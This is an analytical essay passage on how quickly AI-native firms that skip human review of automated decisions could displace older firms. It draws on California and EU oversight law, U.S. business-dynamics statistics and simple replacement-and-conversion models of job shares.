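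AI-written code doesn't always get less attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes one study in which many AI-written changes received no review. In another study it summarizes, of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. Both findings can be true if reviewers skip many AI-written changes and work harder on the rest.

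None of these figures compares young organizations with old ones, and the first and third claims about AI can't be tested without that comparison. A useful survey would ask young and old firms of similar size in the same industry what share of their software's actions a person could stop before they took effect. It would also ask how many actions a person had stopped in the past month, since reviewers who never stop anything may have excellent software or may not be reading what they approve.

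### What the law requires

A legal duty to keep a person involved applies to firms regardless of when they were founded. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Under the law, employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system's output. If they rely mainly on such a system, a person must confirm the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records. If the reviewer can't confirm the decision, the employer can't use the output.

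National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as often absent. A reviewer who checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave must reject the result, so the reviewer has to look at evidence and not just sign off. Employers must also tell the worker that they relied on the system and name someone to contact. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* lists the state's labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors as enforcers.

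Two National Law Review articles give different dates for when the law takes effect: 1 January 2027 in *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* and 1 July 2027 in *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The later date seems more likely, since the second article lists separate dates for three new laws and gives January for the other two.

The law is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in October 2025 as "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Under the law he signed, Andon Labs would have had to confirm Luna's dismissal decision, which the attendance records would have made easy. A Californian company that used gig workers as Klarna does could probably let software drop them. An employer might also avoid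 the duty to confirm a decision by claiming that the software was only one of several factors.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of decision. For uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, dismissal and scoring individuals' creditworthiness, Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that a person can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the articles nearly define human control as both authority and practical ability. They don't require a person to approve every decision, so a lender could comply while its software approved most loans alone. Alder's loans would probably fall outside the credit category because they go to companies.

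Those duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit and employment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for such uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Human review is not an imprint if an old firm keeps it only because the law requires it. But the law in force when a firm starts is one of its founding conditions. A European consumer lender that opens in 2026 can hire its staff and build its software before the oversight duties apply, while one that opens in 2028 must plan for them from the start. The postponement of those duties will have left an imprint if the first lender later adds a reviewer who can technically stop the software but never has time to read a file, while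 the second gives its reviewers enough time.

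## Business statistics: how fast new firms replace old ones

Even if every AI-native lender starts without human review and never adds it, most borrowers will still deal with older lenders until the new ones grow large. The decline of human review would therefore depend on how quickly new firms take business from old ones. Official statistics measure this shift fairly well for jobs, which are a rough guide to who makes decisions.

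### Many new firms, few new jobs

The main American source is the Business Dynamics Statistics, a yearly count of firms with paid employees. The latest edition, announced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025), covers 1978 to 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Is U.S. Entrepreneurship Declining?* (2024) reports 519,559 new firms in 2022, a figure from the previous edition.

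Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story* lists 5.53 million employers with fewer than 500 staff in that year. There were also about 21,000 larger employers, so new firms made up about 9.4% of the total. Firms close at a similar rate. Newman and Fikri of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, put the 2021 startup rate at 8.9% and the closure rate at 9.0%, though the newest closure figures are noisy.

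New firms' share of jobs is much smaller. Ryan Decker (2025), in *What does the pandemic surge in (U.S.) startups mean?*, reports that new firms added 1.9 million jobs a year from 2022 to 2024. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) implies a private workforce of about 136 million, so new firms took about 1.4% of jobs a year. The average new firm would have fewer than four employees, compared with about 24 at the average firm. (Decker's figure comes from a different data set, which defines firms by their tax numbers, so the 1.4% is approximate.)

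In 2019, about 90% of employees at U.S. firms worked for firms more than five years old, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics Trace Evolution of Job Growth, Employment at U.S. Firms* (2022). In the information sector, which includes software publishers, the share was nearly 95%.

International figures are harder to compare because countries define a new business differently. Ten-year survival seems similar in the United States and Portugal. About 34% of new American workplaces last ten years, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, and Geroski and colleagues found that 30% of the Portuguese firms founded in 1983 did. Recent trends in business formation differ more. Decker finds that it surged after 2019 in the United States, Australia and France, but not in most of the other countries he studied.

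### The simplest model of replacement

Let *e* be the share of jobs that new firms take each year. If all firms fare alike once they have opened, the share of jobs in firms founded since the starting date is

*share after t years = 1 − (1 − e)^t*

The same formula works for the number of firms if *e* is the share of firms that are new.

| | New each year | Years until half are new |
|---|---|---|
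| Jobs, illustrative rate | 2% | 34 |
| Firms, illustrative rate | 9% | 7 |
| Jobs, recent American rate | 1.4% | 49 |
| Firms, American rate in 2022 | 9.4% | 7 |

The old generation should become a minority within seven years if we count firms, but only after almost half a century if we count jobs. Both estimates can be right. Suppose a town has one employer of 1,000 people and 99 shops with five staff each. If new shops replaced all 99 old ones over a decade, 99% of the town's firms would be new, but two thirds of its workers would still have the same employer.

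The pace also varies by industry. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *43.9 percent of private employment in business establishments* (2019), workplaces less than a year old had 4.7% of the jobs in hotels and restaurants but only 0.7% in manufacturing. At those rates, half of the jobs would be in new workplaces after 14 years in hotels and restaurants and after 99 years in manufacturing.

### Do all firms fare alike?

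New American workplaces close at a higher rate than older ones. About a third of new workplaces close within two years and half within five, but 76% of those that reach ten years also reach fifteen. The survivors also grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2010) followed workplaces that opened in the year to March 1994 and found that 26% were still open in 2009. They employed 62% as many people as the whole group had at the start, so the average survivor was about 2.4 times as large as the average workplace in the original group.

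For jobs, the closures and the growth roughly cancel out. *The Age of Oregon’s Private Business Establishments* (Grimoldby, 2026) reports that workplaces less than a year old had 3% of American private jobs in March 2025. At that rate, if total employment is steady, the simple model predicts that a group of new workplaces will have 63% of its original jobs after 15 years (0.97¹⁵). The actual figure was 62%. The model also predicts that workplaces opened before March 1993 would have 38% of jobs by March 2025 (0.97³²), which matches the share Grimoldby reports. The close match must be partly luck, since total employment grew and the entry rate was not constant, but the assumption of equal fates seems good enough for a rough forecast of jobs.

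The model is less accurate for the number of workplaces. About 11% were less than a year old in 2025, so it predicts that around 70% were no more than ten years old. The actual figure was lower, at 57%, because many young workplaces close.

The Census Bureau reports that young firms' net job creation rate has usually been 15% to 20% a year, while the rate at older firms has been around zero. Most of this difference may come from new firms hiring their first staff, so it doesn't show that young firms will soon overtake old ones. For example, if young firms have 10% of all jobs, new firms that add 1.4% of all jobs each year raise the young group's employment by 14% before any existing young firm grows.

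The average can hide a few very large successes. Suppose 1,000 lenders open with four employees each. Ten years later 339 are left: 338 have six employees each and one has 5,000. That one lender employs 71% of the surviving lenders' workers. If people review its loans, most of those workers are at a lender with human review, even if the other 338 lenders have none.

AI-native firms might also grow faster than other firms of the same age. If they started with 1% of an industry's jobs and their employment grew 20% a year relative to everyone else's, they would have about 6% of the jobs after ten years. At 50% a year they would have 37%, but few groups of firms keep up such a lead for a decade. Early failures could also offset this faster growth, particularly if many AI-native firms enter the same market at once.

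### Adding conversion

The model so far leaves out existing firms that change. Let *u* be the share of jobs in firms that use the new model, which here means making decisions without human review. Let *a* be the fraction of new firms' jobs that are in firms on that model, and *c* the fraction of old-model employment that converts each year. Then

*yearly rise in u = (1 − u) × (a × e + c)*

With *e* at 2% and *a* at 25%, new firms add only half a percentage point to *u* in the first year. After ten years, *u* reaches about 5% if no old firm converts, or about 30% if 3% of old-model employment converts each year.

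The next table uses the recent American figure of 1.4% for *e* and gives *u* after ten years.

| | No conversion | 1% a year converts | 3% a year converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of new firms on the new model | 3% | 13% | 29% |
| All new firms on the new model | 13% | 22% | 36% |

Converting 1% of old-model employment a year has about the same effect as raising the share of new firms that use the new model from 25% to 100%. For forecasting the next ten years, an accurate estimate of *c* therefore matters more than knowing how AI-native founders organize their firms.

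Researchers know least about *c*. Klarna and the software company that doubled its output of code show that established firms can reduce human control quickly, but we can't estimate a rate from two firms chosen because they were interesting. Canada's official survey gives a rough upper guide. If the whole two-percentage-point rise in businesses' use of AI decision-making systems between 2025 and 2026 came from replacing a person's judgment, *c* might be around 2%, though the survey counts businesses rather than jobs.

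One of the equation's two assumptions that favour the new model is that new firms on the old model take jobs only from other old-model firms. If they instead take jobs from all firms in proportion to size, *u* can never rise above *a* without conversion. For example, if a quarter of new firms dispense with human review, the share of jobs in such firms would level off at a quarter. The assumption makes little difference over ten years, since *u* would still be a little over 3% with the recent American figures.

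It also assumes that firms never convert back. Suppose 1% of new-model employment returns to human review each year, perhaps because an insurer requires it or a bad update causes losses. If 3% converts the other way and a quarter of new firms use the new model, *u* would level off at about 77%.

### Jobs and decisions

Both models measure a firm's importance by its number of employees, which could badly understate the importance of firms designed to have few. If AI-native lenders handled ten times as many loans per employee as older lenders, they would handle about 34% of the industry's loans with only 5% of its jobs.

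Today's small firms show no sign of such an advantage. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, American firms with fewer than 500 employees have 45.9% of private-sector employees but only 35% of receipts. Most of them, though, are businesses such as shops and construction firms, and few were built around AI. For lending, the share of loans would be a better measure than jobs or receipts, and regulators in some countries already collect some of the data needed.

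### Where productivity growth comes from

Economists have long estimated how much change comes from new firms and how much from existing ones by splitting an industry's productivity growth into improvement inside continuing businesses, shifts of work between them, and the effect of businesses opening and closing.

Suppose two lenders have 50 employees each. Each employee at the first processes ten loans a day and each employee at the second processes six, so the average is eight. Ten years later, the first lender has improved to 12, while the second has closed and been replaced by a new lender with 50 employees, who also process 12 each. The average has risen by four. Improvement inside the first lender accounts for one of those four, because half the workers each process two more loans. Entry and exit account for the other three. The new lender is four above the old average and the closed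 one was two below it, and each employs half the workers, so entry adds two and exit adds one.

*Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) applied this method to American factories. Between 1977 and 1987, openings and closures accounted for about a quarter of the growth in multifactor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including labour and machinery). Improvement inside factories that stayed open accounted for about half.

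Retailing was very different. In a 2006 paper on American shops in the 1990s, the same three economists found that nearly all growth in labour productivity came from productive new shops replacing less productive ones. However, national chains opened many of the best new shops. A new shop in the data can be an old firm expanding, so a chain's founding model may have spread through its new shops.

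In *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow studied American firms from 1983 to 2013. They inferred that most productivity growth came from existing firms, partly because firms less than five years old had a modest share of jobs. They also concluded that firms improving their own products contributed more to growth than firms taking over other firms' products.

These results suggest that existing firms usually do much of the adapting, which favours conversion over cohort replacement. But a firm's productivity can rise without any change in how it makes decisions. If Alder's officers get faster computers but still sign every loan in pairs, the economists would record improvement within the firm even though a researcher studying imprinting would record persistence.

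### The long decline and the recent surge

New firms have been replacing old ones more slowly in the United States for decades. The Congressional Research Service reports that the annual entry rate of workplaces fell from 15.1% in 1978 to 11.6% in 2022, and that jobs created by new workplaces fell from 6.8% of employment to 4.5%. Both sets of figures include new sites of existing firms. The Economic Innovation Group's index of dynamism, which combines eight measures including startup rates and jobs in young firms, has fallen by more than 24% in the average state since the early 1990s. The Congressional Research Service lists difficulty in raising money and a declining working-age population among the suggested causes.

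In Grimoldby's figures, the share of American private jobs in workplaces at least 21 years old rose from 49% in 2015 to 57% in 2025. In the simple model, that corresponds to a fall in the yearly replacement rate from about 3.3% to 2.6%.

Business formation rose sharply in the middle of 2020. Applications for the tax numbers that employers need rose from 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.5 million in 2023. Many of these applicants never hire anyone. ADP Research reports that the share of applications with strong signs that the applicant planned to hire fell from 58% in March 2005 to 36% in March 2025.

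Even so, the surge was real. *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic* (Decker and Haltiwanger, 2024) also found a jump in new firms in Census Bureau data that include only businesses with employees and group together all tax numbers under common ownership. This addressed sceptics' suggestions that the surge might consist of gig workers, or of old companies getting new tax numbers. The new firms were smaller than usual at first, so the number of jobs they created rose less than the number of firms.

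The surge began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have started it. Decker finds that the surge was stronger in industries where entry had historically risen with government spending and easier credit, which suggests that pandemic policy helped. He thinks AI may have contributed to the later growth in technology firms.

The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) projected that applications filed in June 2026 would produce 29,741 new employers within a year, only about 6% more than the 28,166 it projected from June 2024 applications (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024). However, the bureau revised its data between the two projections.

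Even a much larger increase would leave replacement slow. In the AI-exposed industries that Bena and colleagues studied, startup formation rose by 20%. If new firms' share of jobs rose by the same percentage across the whole economy, half of all jobs would be in new firms after 41 years instead of 49. New firms' employment in those industries rose by 7%, and an increase of that size in their share of jobs across the economy would shorten the time only to 46 years.

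### Replacement without new firms

Existing firms can use a new organizational model at new sites. According to Decker, new workplaces added about 4 million jobs a year between 2021 and 2024. New firms accounted for 1.9 million of these, so roughly half were at new sites of existing firms. In the leading technology sectors, new sites of existing firms increased more than new firms did. A bank that can't persuade its loan officers to give up reviewing loans, for example, could keep them and open an online lender at a new site, with different staff and no reviewers.

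Acquisitions can change how old firms operate faster than new firms can replace them. An AI-native company that bought a lender with 1% of the industry's jobs could change the lender's decision-making within months. That one purchase would affect nearly as many jobs as new firms do in a typical year. Acquisitions were common among the SPEC firms.

Statistics on firm age can't show which firm's way of working survives an acquisition. Suppose a bank founded in 1920 buys an AI-native lender. The lender's employees now work for an old firm, so employment at young firms appears to fall. The figures would be the same whether the bank adopted the lender's software for every loan or made the lender's staff start signing loans in pairs.

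Outsourcing could be faster still, because the supplier needs few staff and its customers stay in business. In an industry of 1,000 lenders with 50 employees each, suppose a new company with 100 employees sells software that approves loans, and 500 lenders let it decide without review. The new company would have about 0.2% of the industry's jobs, but its software would decide the loans at half the lenders. None of those lenders would have closed, and none would have shrunk if they gave their loan officers other work. To detect the change, statisticians would have to survey each lender about whose software it uses and whether anyone there can still refuse a loan the software has approved.
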